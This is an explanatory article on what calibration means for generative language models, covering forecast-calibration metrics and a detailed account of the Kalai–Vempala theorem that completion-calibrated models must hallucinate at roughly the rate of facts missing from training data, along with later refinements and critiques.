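# Calibration in generative language models, and why it conflicts with avoiding false statements

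## What calibration means for a model that writes text

Calibration is a property of probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Statisticians developed the idea for weather forecasts, and machine-learning researchers later applied it to classifiers, programs that sort an image or a sentence into one of a few categories. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also assign probabilities, but people mostly use them to write. It is not obvious what would make a piece of writing calibrated, and researchers have used the word to mean several different things.

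The differences matter because of hallucination. A completion is the text a model produces after a prompt, or with no prompt, and a hallucination is a plausible completion that states something false. According to one line of theory, a calibrated language model must hallucinate at a certain rate. Other researchers treat calibration as a way to help reduce hallucination, since a model with accurate confidence in its answers could withhold the doubtful ones. These claims are compatible because "calibration" refers to a different property in each.

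### One distribution, two uses

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. It treats a text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability D to every possible sequence. By the ordinary rules of probability, that number breaks up into a chain of next-token predictions:

D(t₁ t₂ … tₘ) = D(t₁) × D(t₂ | t₁) × … × D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of a whole document, and the right side is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. You can compute either side from the other, so any language model can either predict text someone else is writing or generate its own. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call this equivalence mathematically trivial but point out that people want different things from a predictor and a generator.

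"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday because of the reviews. If Alexa's friend were typing this on a phone, a good keyboard would suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", perhaps along with "salad". People often write sentences like this, so a model that gives this kind of sentence a high probability is predicting well. But if the model generates such sentences unaided from the same probability distribution, filling in a name, dish, restaurant, day and reason, almost all of them will be false, because almost no random combination of these details matches a lunch that somebody ate.

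Developers first train a model to assign as high a probability as possible to a very large body of text. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some responses over others. Post-training can also teach abstention, which means declining to assert an answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A base model is unlikely to abstain in the middle of a sentence because, as Kalai and Vempala remark, the writers of its training documents seldom break off to say they don't know.

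### The weather forecaster

The standard definition of calibration comes from A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster gives a probability of rain each day over a long period. For each value ω, p is the proportion of rainy days among those with a forecast close to ω. Plotting p against ω gives the forecaster's calibration curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal, p = ω. If it rains on only 20 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, a listener might do well to treat "30" as "20". The test also works for ranges. If a forecaster gives intervals that should contain the next day's maximum temperature with 75 percent probability, three in four of them should contain it.

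The test requires only a record of forecasts and outcomes, not the "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday, a notion whose practical meaning Dawid doubted. This is a large part of why the idea applies so well to language models. Anyone with an answer key can count a model's correct answers, even though nobody can name the true probability that a particular answer is right. The paper's main theorem is that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before the next forecast, must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run, however bad his record looks. His opinion of his own calibration therefore can't replace checking his forecasts against the outcomes.

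Definitions of calibration vary in strictness. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a minimal requirement that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. A somewhat stricter definition requires the two to match on the days when the forecast exceeded some threshold. Dawid required a match at every level of the forecast. The differences matter because a conclusion that needs only a weak form of calibration applies to more models.

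### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibrated forecasts can be useless. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, as Dawid noted, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Suppose three forecasters work in a town where it rains on 60 days out of 200. The averager gives 30 percent every day. The sharp forecaster gives 90 percent on 50 days, and it rains on 45 of them. He gives 10 percent on the other 150, and it rains on 15 of them. The overconfident forecaster picks out the same 50 days but gives 100 percent for them and 0 percent for the rest.

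| Forecaster | Forecasts | Rain followed on | Correct wet-or-dry calls | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averager | 30% on 200 days | 60 days | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sharp and calibrated | 90% on 50 days; 10% on 150 days | 45 days; 15 days | 90% | 0.86 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Accurate but overconfident | 100% on 50 days; 0% on 150 days | 45 days; 15 days | 90% | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

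Accuracy here is the share of days a forecaster gets right if we read anything above 50 percent as "rain". The averager never predicts rain, so he is right on the 140 dry days. Discrimination is the ability to tell wet days from dry ones in advance. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting half. The averager scores 0.5, which is the level of chance.

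Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures distance from the diagonal. Sort the N forecasts into groups B₁, B₂ and so on, each holding forecasts of similar confidence. In each group take the gap between the average confidence, conf(Bₘ), and the share of forecasts that came true, acc(Bₘ). Then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size |Bₘ|:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The overconfident forecaster has a ten-point gap both on a quarter of the days (100 against 90) and on the rest (0 against 10), so the average gap is 0.10.

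For a language model, the event being forecast is "this answer is correct" rather than "it rained". Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, ECE compares confidence with that share group by group, and discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that none of these measures can replace another. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the confidences, so raising them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged. ECE doesn't measure discrimination, so a model can push it towards zero with the averager's trick of giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study from the AI company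 Anthropic, used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while others cut the confidence scale into equal intervals. Because of this variation, small differences between ECE figures from different papers are not worth much attention.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and what DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call refinement, which the averager lacks. Roughly, one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another if her forecasts lie closer to 0 and 1. The averager is the least refined of all calibrated forecasters, and someone who announces 0 or 100 percent every day and is always right is the most refined. DeGroot and Fienberg showed that any scoring rule under which forecasters get their best expected score only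 by reporting what they believe, such as the Brier score, splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement. In the table, the averager's 0.21 and the sharp forecaster's 0.09 come entirely from lack of refinement. The overconfident forecaster's score is the same 0.09 plus 0.01 for miscalibration.

Overconfidence did little harm here, and a farmer forced to choose would sensibly take the overconfident forecaster over the calibrated but uninformative one. That ranking could change where a confident mistake does a lot of harm. But it is a reason not to treat good calibration as a merit in a model until someone has also reported how well the model's confidence discriminates between right and wrong answers.

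### Calibrated tokens

To measure a language model's calibration, we first have to decide what to check against the outcomes. A rain forecast gives one probability for one event, but a language model produces a new set of probabilities at every token, and a paragraph may contain hundreds of tokens.

In the most literal sense, calibration applies to a model's next-token probabilities. Among all the places where a calibrated model gives some token a 30 percent chance of coming next, that token comes next about 30 percent of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that base models typically pass this test. When one token is the whole answer, as with the letter in a multiple-choice question, its probability is the model's confidence in that answer. In other text, next-token probabilities are much less informative about facts.

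A language model can have calibrated token probabilities and still write gibberish. The trigram model, which was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, is an example. It predicts each word from only the previous two, using what is in effect a large table of how often each word followed each pair of words, so its token probabilities are calibrated more or less automatically. Kalai and Vempala observe that hallucination was never much of a problem for trigram models, because text that makes no sense doesn't mislead readers.

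Kalai and colleagues give an example with two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", whose correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only the previous two words, "out of", to predict the next one, so it must treat both prompts alike. If the prompts are equally common, a trigram model that gives "her" and "his" 50 percent each matches the frequencies perfectly but produces the wrong ending half the time, and no trigram model can do better on this pair.

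Modern models have far longer memories, but a second difficulty remains, which is that the same answer can be worded in several ways. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose it gives these wordings probabilities of 40, 30 and 25 percent. Then the probability that the first token is "Paris" is 40 percent, although the model puts 95 percent on Paris being the answer. The 40 percent may be a perfectly calibrated forecast of how an answer will begin, but it understates the model's confidence that Paris is the capital. Kadavath and colleagues met the same problem with quiz questions, where the probability is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They got calibrated answers by showing the model lettered options and reading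 off the probability of each letter. This works for quizzes but is not much help with open-ended text such as a biography.

### Calibrated completions

Kalai and Vempala deal with the problem of wordings by changing the unit. Instead of tokens they consider pieces of information, such as who ate what and where, and add up all the texts that convey the same one. Write p(y) for how often real text states a piece of information y, and g(y) for how often the model does when it writes. The model has completion calibration if, for every probability z,

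E[ p(y) | g(y) = z ] = z

In words, take all the statements that the model produces with probability z. Their average frequency in real text must also be z.

A calibrated model can still produce many false statements. Suppose a model produces each of 200 statements with probability 0.001, so that together they make up 20 percent of its output. In real text, 20 of the statements occur with frequency 0.01 each, and the other 180 are false and never occur. The average frequency over the 200 is 20 × 0.01 / 200 = 0.001, which equals the model's probability for each statement, so the model is calibrated on this group. The 180 false statements make up 18 percent of its output.

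Completion calibration compares a model's output with the text it learned to predict, so truth matters only indirectly, through whatever truth that text contains. Like ordinary calibration, it is a weak requirement. A model that reproduced the frequencies of real text exactly would satisfy it, but so would a model that produced every possible statement equally often, which would be about as useful as a forecaster who always predicts the average.

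The definition is very hard to check because a single fact has exponentially many wordings, and nobody can add up the probabilities of them all. Kalai and Vempala concede this and suggest experiments in artificial settings where each fact has one canonical form. They also reprint the calibration curves of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, but warn that those curves come from a multiple-choice test and measure something else. Readers can easily miss this warning and mistake evidence about the answer letters A to D for direct evidence about completion calibration. Completion calibration is the kind that conflicts with avoiding false statements, and a theorem makes this conflict precise.

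### Calibrated confidence

Confidence calibration is closer to what most people mean by calibration. If a model assigns probability q to each of a set of answers being correct, about a fraction q of them should be correct. This measures the model's probabilities against truth, or at least agreement with an answer key, rather than frequency in text. A model that writes prose doesn't automatically report q, so applying this definition requires choosing how to obtain it.

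Nakkiran and colleagues get it by sampling. They put the same question to a model many times, have a second model boil each response down to a short answer, and count. If 70 responses in 100 amount to "Paris" in one wording or another, then the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70 percent. In symbols, the probability of an answer k to a question x is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses z that boil down to k:

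π(k) = Σ D(z | x), over all z that mean k

The confidence is the largest of these values. The model is calibrated if, among questions where that value is 70 percent, its most common answer is right 70 percent of the time. Confidence and completions are most closely related here, because the confidence summarizes the model's own completions. But matching the frequencies of a body of text is still a different standard from answering correctly, because a model could match a very misinformed body of text and do badly against the answer key.

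Kadavath and colleagues take probabilities from two other sources. For P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to "True". P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. They add an extra output to the model and train it to predict this probability.

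One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This is convenient because the reader of a chatbot sees the text but not the probabilities behind it. But *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that the model generates a stated confidence, such as "Confidence: 80%", as part of its output, so calibration requires the meaning of those tokens to match the chance that the answer is right. If an answer has a two-in-three chance of being correct, the model should print 67 percent. The printed number can be poorly calibrated even when the model's other probabilities are excellent. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but the confidence they printed followed a separate and almost unrelated direction in that activity (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means no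 relation and 1 means the same direction).

Studies disagree about which source of confidence estimates is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons in which stated confidence beat probabilities estimated by sampling, token probabilities beat stated confidence on less common questions, and agreement among sampled answers beat stated confidence. It adds that the best source can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. Saying only that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense are right that every evaluation should name the signal it tested.

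Kalai and colleagues propose behavioural calibration, in which a model is given a threshold t, answers when its chance of being right exceeds t, and abstains otherwise. An auditor can test for this by varying t and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability or adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings. The proposal leaves open whether existing models behave this way.

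### A stranger's birthday

One question shows how much these senses of calibration differ. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, to give Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, it is an arbitrary fact that no pattern in the data allows anyone to infer. Ignoring leap years and assuming that births fall evenly over the year, the best a predictor can do is give each of the 365 dates equal probability.

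When the model writes a stranger's birthday in the same day-month format, it gives "03" a probability of 12/365, because every month has a third day, and then gives each month a probability of 1/12. These token probabilities are calibrated because they match the frequencies over many strangers. Multiplied together, they give the third of July a probability of 1/365.

The model's completions are also calibrated. Real text that gives this person's birthday always gives the same date, so that date has frequency 1 and the other 364 have frequency 0. The average over all 365 dates is 1/365, which is the probability the model assigns to each. But if the model writes by sampling from this distribution, it states a false birthday 364 times in 365, or 99.7 percent of the time. If it always wrote "I don't know" instead, it would lose completion calibration, because the text it is supposed to match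 gives a date at this point.

Confidence calibration does not require the model to guess a birthday. If the model names the third of July with a confidence of 1/365, and does the same for many strangers, it will be right about once in 365 times, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it is almost always wrong. It would be just as well calibrated if it assigned 1/365 confidence to each date and answered "I don't know". Sampling would then no longer recover the 1/365, because every sample would be an abstention. One would have to propose the third of July and ask the model for P(True).

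A model that doesn't know a person's birthday and must state its confidence in a guess should say about 0.3 percent. Kalai and colleagues remark that telling someone you are "1/365 certain" of a birthday is unnatural, and in ordinary speech "I don't know" conveys the same thing. A model that gave a date with "Confidence: 80%" beside it would overstate its confidence by nearly 80 percentage points. Under behavioural calibration, the model should abstain at any confidence threshold of 1/365 or more, which includes every threshold a person would set for a practical purpose. If it were told to guess regardless, with a threshold of zero, it would give a date.

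## The proof that a calibrated model must sometimes state falsehoods

A calibrated model that states a stranger's birthday is almost always wrong, and Kalai and Vempala proved a similar result for everything a model writes. If a model has completion calibration and learned from a finite sample of arbitrary facts, the share of its statements that are false must be at least roughly as large as the share of new text that would state facts missing from the sample. They first circulated the paper in 2023 and published it in June 2024 at the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing. The theorem covers every method of turning a training set into a probability distribution, so neither a new architecture nor cleaner data avoids this bound.

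### An idealized world

Kalai and Vempala call any plausible piece of information a factoid, whether it is true or false. One example is the claim that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Each document contains at most one factoid, although many differently worded documents can contain the same one. The training set consists of n documents drawn independently from a fixed distribution of real text, and none of them has errors. The model then writes without a prompt.

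As before, p(y) is how often real text states a factoid y, and g(y) is how often the model does. A factoid y is a fact if p(y) > 0 and a hallucination otherwise. H is the set of all hallucinations, so g(H) is the model's hallucination rate, and U is the set of factoids that don't appear in the training set. Every hallucination belongs to U, because the training set contains no errors. But U also contains the facts missing from the training set, and a learner cannot distinguish these from the hallucinations.

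Real training data contains mistakes and goes out of date. The proof assumes data without these problems, so it shows that a calibrated model hallucinates even when its training data is accurate and current.

Suppose a toy world has 1,000,000 factoids, of which 1,000 are facts, and the training set has 1,000 documents, each stating one fact chosen uniformly at random. A given fact is absent from one document with probability 0.999, so it is absent from all 1,000 with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. On average, the training set contains about 632 of the facts and omits the other 368.

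### Estimating what the sample missed

The missing mass, p(U), is the probability that a fact stated in new text does not appear in the training data. In the toy world it is 0.368, since 368 of 1,000 equally common facts are missing. A developer can't compute it this way for real text, because she would need to know how common the missing facts are.

She can estimate it, though, with the Good–Turing method, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. She counts the facts that appear exactly once in the training data and divides by the number of training documents. The result is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the "monofact" estimate. The method works because, if she removes one document at random, its fact is missing from the others exactly when it is a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore the share of documents that would have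 contained a new fact had they arrived last, and the next document should contain a new fact about as often.

The estimate works for any distribution of facts, however uneven. On average it exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/n, and in a single sample the two rarely differ by more than a small multiple of 1/√n. In the toy world, about 368 facts appear exactly once and another 264 appear more than once, so the singleton rate is also 0.368. The number of facts seen once equals the number never seen only because of the sizes chosen for this example.

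### Measuring miscalibration

To measure how far a model departs from completion calibration, Kalai and Vempala sort the factoids into bins according to the probability the model gives them. Within each bin they replace every factoid's real frequency by the average for the bin, p̄(y). Miscalibration is half the total gap between these averages and the model's probabilities:

Mis(g, p) = ½ Σ | p̄(y) − g(y) |, summed over all factoids y

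The result, which lies between 0 and 1, is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the averaged one. In the strictest version, each bin holds only factoids with exactly the same probability. A coarser version uses a fixed number b of bins, each with a roughly equal share of the model's output. The theorem holds for both, and also for bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale.

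Because calibration averages over each bin, a calibrated model only has to give each bin the right total probability, regardless of which factoids in it are facts.

### Four models of the toy world

| Model | Probability of each fact in the training set | Probability of each unseen factoid | Miscalibration | False statements | Learnable from the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.001 | 0.001 for the 368 missed facts; 0 for the rest | 0 | 0% | No |
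| Memoriser | 0.00158 | 0 | 0.368 | 0% | Yes |
| Calibrated learner | 0.001 | 0.000000368 | about 0 | 36.8% | Yes |
| Uniform distribution | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 | 99.9% | Needs no sample |

Calibration and truth are compatible in principle, because the true distribution is perfectly calibrated and never produces a falsehood. But nobody can learn this distribution from the sample. A learner would have to pick out the 368 missed facts from 999,368 unseen factoids that all look equally plausible, and the number of possible selections has more than 1,400 digits.

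The memoriser repeats the 632 facts in its training set, each equally often. It never states a falsehood, but it is miscalibrated by 0.368 because it gives no probability to unseen factoids, while new text would state one of the missed facts 36.8 percent of the time. It would be miscalibrated by the same amount if it repeated each fact in proportion to how often that fact appeared in training.

The calibrated learner gives the unseen factoids their correct total probability of 0.368. Since it can't distinguish the facts among them, it spreads this probability evenly over all 999,368. It is calibrated, apart from the small error in the singleton rate, but only about one in 2,700 of its new statements is true. The uniform distribution is also calibrated, because it gives every factoid a probability of one in a million, which equals the average real frequency over all factoids.

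A developer can also choose a model between the memoriser and the calibrated learner. A model that makes a new statement 10 percent of the time would state a falsehood about 10 percent of the time and be miscalibrated by 0.268. In this world, lowering the rate of false statements by one percentage point increases miscalibration by 0.01.

The conflict disappears if the sample is large enough. With 5,000 training documents instead of 1,000, the missing mass falls to 0.7 percent, and with 10,000 it is below 0.01 percent, so a calibrated learner could be almost entirely truthful. The conflict also disappears if the facts follow a pattern. If every thousandth factoid on some list were true, a learner could infer this from the sample and state the facts that the sample missed as well as those it contained.

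Outside the toy world, more data may not help as much. Kalai and Vempala note that many kinds of data contain a few very common items and many rare ones, and that the fraction of items that appear exactly once then often stays constant as the dataset grows. The minutes of public meetings, for example, contain many unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else.

### The bound, term by term

The simplest form of the result is Corollary 1 in the paper. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of world and training set, the hallucination rate of any learned model satisfies

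g(H) ≥ singleton rate − Mis(g, p) − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

The singleton rate estimates what the sample missed. The miscalibration term is how much a model can reduce its falsehoods by departing from calibration, as the memoriser does. The number s describes how rare facts are among factoids, since the theorem assumes that there are at most e⁻ˢ times as many facts as hallucinations. This ratio should be tiny for lunches or citations. The last term covers the error in estimating the missing mass from the singleton rate and shrinks as the training set grows.

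For a guarantee that holds 99 percent of the time, δ is 0.01. The third term is then 300 times the ratio of facts to hallucinations, and the last term is about 6.2/√n, which Kalai and Vempala round up to 7/√n. In the toy world these two terms are roughly 0.30 and 0.20. Their sum exceeds the singleton rate of 0.368, so the corollary guarantees nothing at 99 percent certainty. At 95 percent certainty, it guarantees that a calibrated model makes false statements at least 14 percent of the time, far below the 36.8 percent found by direct calculation.

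The toy world is too small. With a million facts among a trillion factoids and a million training documents, the singleton rate is still 0.368, but the two error terms add up to less than 0.007, so the corollary guarantees a hallucination rate of at least about 36 percent with 99 percent certainty. Today's models have much larger training sets, so for them the error terms matter mainly when facts aren't rare among the alternatives.

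The miscalibration term is much harder to evaluate because, as *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out, it depends on the true distribution p, which people usually can't observe. A developer who knows her singleton rate therefore doesn't know what hallucination rate the corollary requires of her model. For the same reason, the direct tests of the theorem use artificial worlds where p is known.

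### Why the bound holds

The proof adds up the probability that a calibrated model gives to unseen factoids and then shows that very little of it can land on facts. Start with a model's total probability for U. Miscalibration limits how far the model's probability for any set of factoids can differ from the averaged one, so

g(U) ≥ p̄(U) − Mis(g, p)

If p̄(U) equaled the missing mass p(U) and every unseen factoid were false, the hallucination rate would be at least the missing mass minus the miscalibration. Neither condition holds exactly, and most of the proof shows that both are nearly true.

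Averaging within bins could make p̄(U) smaller than p(U), because it may shift probability from missed facts to observed ones in the same bin. But the observed facts are few, and Kalai and Vempala show that the expected loss is at most the number of observed factoids times the largest expected frequency of any unseen one. In the toy world this is 632 × 0.000000368, or about 0.0002.

Some of the model's new statements may happen to be true. Because the model can't distinguish missed facts from other unseen factoids, the probability it assigns to missed facts is on average no greater than the chance that an unseen factoid is a fact. In the toy world that chance is 368 in 999,368, or about 0.0004.

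Adding the two together shows that, on average, the hallucination rate falls short of the missing mass minus the miscalibration by at most 0.0006. The average is over all the worlds that could have produced the same training set. A model that guessed the true distribution isn't a counterexample, because it would be calibrated and truthful in one of those worlds but badly miscalibrated in nearly all the others.

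A bound on an average still allows occasional large exceptions. To limit them, the proof uses Markov's inequality, under which a nonnegative quantity can exceed k times its average at most 1/k of the time. The corollary loses most of its strength at this step, so the underlying argument is a good deal stronger than the corollary suggests. The corollary replaces the toy world's 0.0006 with the cruder bound 2e⁻ˢ, or 0.002, and multiplies it by 150 to reach 99 percent certainty, which gives the 0.30 that made the guarantee empty. The multiplier is 150 rather than 100 because some of the permitted one percent of failures goes to the Good-Turing estimate.

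### The matching upper bound

No one can improve the lower bound much in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is at most the singleton rate. For any training set, this model, the calibrated learner of the toy world, spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over the unseen factoids and the remainder evenly over the observed ones. Its hallucination rate can't exceed the singleton rate because it gives unseen factoids only that much probability in total. With probability at least 1 − δ, its miscalibration is at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n), which is close to zero for a large training set.

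They concede that this is neither an efficient algorithm nor a good language model. It gives a fact that appears once in the training data the same probability as one that appears a million times. But it shows that calibration alone doesn't force the hallucination rate above the missing mass. A calibrated model may still hallucinate much more often, as the uniform distribution does, so the singleton rate is a minimum and not a prediction of a particular model's hallucination rate.

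### How much depends on the assumptions

Kalai and Vempala identify regularity as their most important assumption. It formalizes the idea that facts are arbitrary: given the training data, every unseen factoid must have the same probability of being a fact and the same expected frequency in text. Real facts are rarely this uniform, so the paper also covers a weaker condition, in which no unseen factoid may exceed the average by more than a factor of r. This weaker condition multiplies the third term of the bound by r.

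In the paper's example, each person eats one random food at one random place each day. If the training data reports a person's lunch on Tuesday, every other lunch for that person that day is false, so the unseen factoids are no longer equally likely. At worst, r equals the number of people times the number of days, but only when a single lunch remains unreported. If half of the lunches are unreported, r is about 2 and the bound hardly changes. People who eat the same thing every day are a greater problem because they make r very large. They also make hallucination less necessary, since a model can learn their habits and fill in the missing lunches correctly.

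For a while it looked as though a large part of the result might depend on the requirement of equal expected frequencies. Without it, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows in proportion to the number of training documents, so a large enough training set might have done away with hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ruled this out. They look at g(U), the probability that the model says something absent from its training data, which they call the innovation rate. If a world has at most K facts, and every unseen factoid is equally likely to be one of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ

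g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K / (δ|U|))

where |U| is the number of unseen factoids. The size of the training set appears only through |U|, which it barely changes. In the toy world with 99 percent certainty, the bracket is 0.90. At least 90 percent of whatever new statements a model makes must be false, and the calibrated learner must hallucinate at least 33 percent of the time, where Corollary 1 guaranteed nothing.

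Das and Srivastava explain that a model can either scatter its probability over many unseen factoids or concentrate it on a few. If it scatters, nearly all of the probability falls on hallucinations because facts are rare. If it concentrates, it has no way to choose the right factoids and will almost certainly pick wrong ones. This argument doesn't use calibration, although calibration does explain why a model would make new statements at all. When Das and Srivastava restate their result in terms of calibration and missing mass, the guarantee weakens by a factor of K + 1 and almost disappears in the toy world. So the stronger guarantee applies to developers who can measure how often their model departs from its training data, not to those who know only that it is calibrated.

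The assumption that facts are rare among factoids is reasonable for lunches and citations, where a person can invent almost unlimited false combinations. It is less reasonable for facts with few alternatives. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so at 99 percent certainty the third term is at least 300/364, or 0.82, and the guarantee is very weak or empty. For yes-or-no questions, the corollary guarantees nothing. Models may still state falsehoods about such facts, but showing that they must would require another proof.

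The theorem also leaves out prompts, except for a single fixed prompt that begins every document. This is a bigger gap, because people mostly use chatbots by asking them things. Kalai and Vempala note that prompts can make false statements more or less likely. If a prompt already contains all the facts, the model has nothing left to make up, but "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named..." has no true completion. The later formalism of Kalai and colleagues includes prompts.

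The theorem also does not prove that training produces calibrated models. Training minimizes log-loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns lower probability to the text that actually came next. Kalai and Vempala show that a model can have low log-loss without hallucinating often. Their example takes any model and makes it write only the word "yay" 99 percent of the time and otherwise write as before. The altered model hallucinates less than 1 percent of the time. Its log-loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is small compared with the total log-loss of a long document, yet it is grossly miscalibrated. Kalai and Vempala cite earlier work that derives calibration from minimizing log-loss in deep networks, but note that it concerned a different architecture and a different notion of calibration. Whether real base models have completion calibration is therefore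 an empirical question.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" acknowledges that some of its simplifications might affect the result. Real facts overlap. For example, if Alexa Wilkins had a sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has eaten at Salumeria at some point. Real documents also contain many facts each, which might make models hallucinate less than the theorem requires.

### Facts the theorem does not cover

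The bound applies separately to each kind of fact, so the same model may have to hallucinate often about one subject and rarely about another. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of the posts about people's lunches state something found nowhere else. A calibrated model would then have to be wrong in about half of its statements about lunch.

References to books and articles are different, because text tends to repeat them. Authors and institutions want people to find their publications, and even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, an institutional web page and several indexes. The missing mass for references should be low, except perhaps for publications from the last few days, so the theorem does not imply that a calibrated model must invent references.

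Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The paper opens with lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine after submitting non-existent cases that a chatbot had produced. The theorem doesn't explain these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity might be the cause, since a model has to store references along with everything else it learns. If so, developers might be able to fix the problem without giving up calibration. Letting the model consult a database of facts could also help, even if the database came entirely from the training data, because it would supply facts that the model had seen but not retained.

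They also exclude systematic facts, whose truth follows from a rule. A model may never have seen the statement that 572 is less than 120,523, but it can learn how to compare numbers, so the lack of data that the theorem describes wouldn't explain a wrong comparison. They also see no clear statistical reason for a model to add false details when summarizing a document, because one could check the summary against the document and discard the mistakes.

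These exclusions remove much of what people complain about as hallucination. They leave the large class of minor, specific facts about people and events that someone wrote down once.

### Which calibration the title refers to

The theorem in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" concerns completion calibration. It does not imply that a model can't be both truthful and honest about its uncertainty, though the title is easy to misread that way if "calibrated" is taken to mean confidence calibration.

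The memoriser is miscalibrated by 0.368 in the sense of the theorem, but its confidence in whether factoids are true can still be perfectly calibrated. Asked to judge a set of factoids, it could assign a probability of 100 percent to the 632 in its training data, all of which are true, and 0.037 percent to each of the others, of which 0.037 percent are true. It can do this and still generate only factoids from its training data, so it never states a falsehood.

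Researchers also sometimes conflate the two meanings. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* describes a language model as calibrated if, among the statements to which it assigns a probability near q, a proportion q is true. That is confidence calibration, and the toy world's calibrated learner would fail this test badly, because it gives each fact in its training set a probability of 0.001, yet all of those statements are true, not one in a thousand. The paper then uses Kalai and Vempala's bound, to which this description doesn't apply.

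Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, make a more general objection. They distinguish between estimating a distribution and giving a good answer. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, a model that imitates accurate reports of past tosses will say "heads" 60 percent of the time. A model that has to predict the next toss should instead say "heads" every time, because it will then be right 60 percent of the time, whereas saying "heads" only 60 percent of the time would make it right 52 percent of the time. If a user wants to know the probability, the model should state it in words. On this view, the probability that a model generates an answer is not meant to represent confidence in that answer, and they criticize Kalai and Vempala by name for assuming that calibration is appropriate when a model generates text.

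The criticism that nobody should want a calibrated model doesn't affect the proof, which only shows what follows if a model is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala themselves insist that prediction and generation have different requirements, and they expect post-training to reduce hallucination but make models less calibrated. They remark that an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately, which isn't a recommendation to generate text that way. The criticism has some basis in their abstract, where they call the condition "appropriate for generative language models", but this can just as well mean that it is the right way to define calibration for such models.

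Wagner and Abend's proposed alternative for predictions would not remove the falsehoods by itself either. A model that always gives its most likely answer is still wrong about nearly every stranger's birthday. To avoid these errors, it has to be able to abstain or express doubt. The theorem allows both, provided the model departs from completion calibration where necessary.

Das and Srivastava also point out that the formal framework treats a fact as a statement that the source of the training data makes with some frequency. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it said something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. Kalai and Vempala had anticipated this objection, saying that one could define the set of true statements separately and get the same results with more notation. Equating truth with the source text therefore only simplifies the presentation,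 but the proof does require calibration to be defined by text frequencies.

Kalai and Vempala made the wording of "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" more careful over time, though they kept the title. In the abstract of the first version, they called hallucination "necessary" for calibrated models. In the later abstract, they wrote that hallucinations must occur at a certain rate, and in the published text they warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Vempala separated these two ideas more clearly in a talk on a later paper by Kalai and colleagues. He said that pretrained models are calibrated and can't tell fact from fiction, and he presented behavioural calibration as a separate goal for the models that people use.

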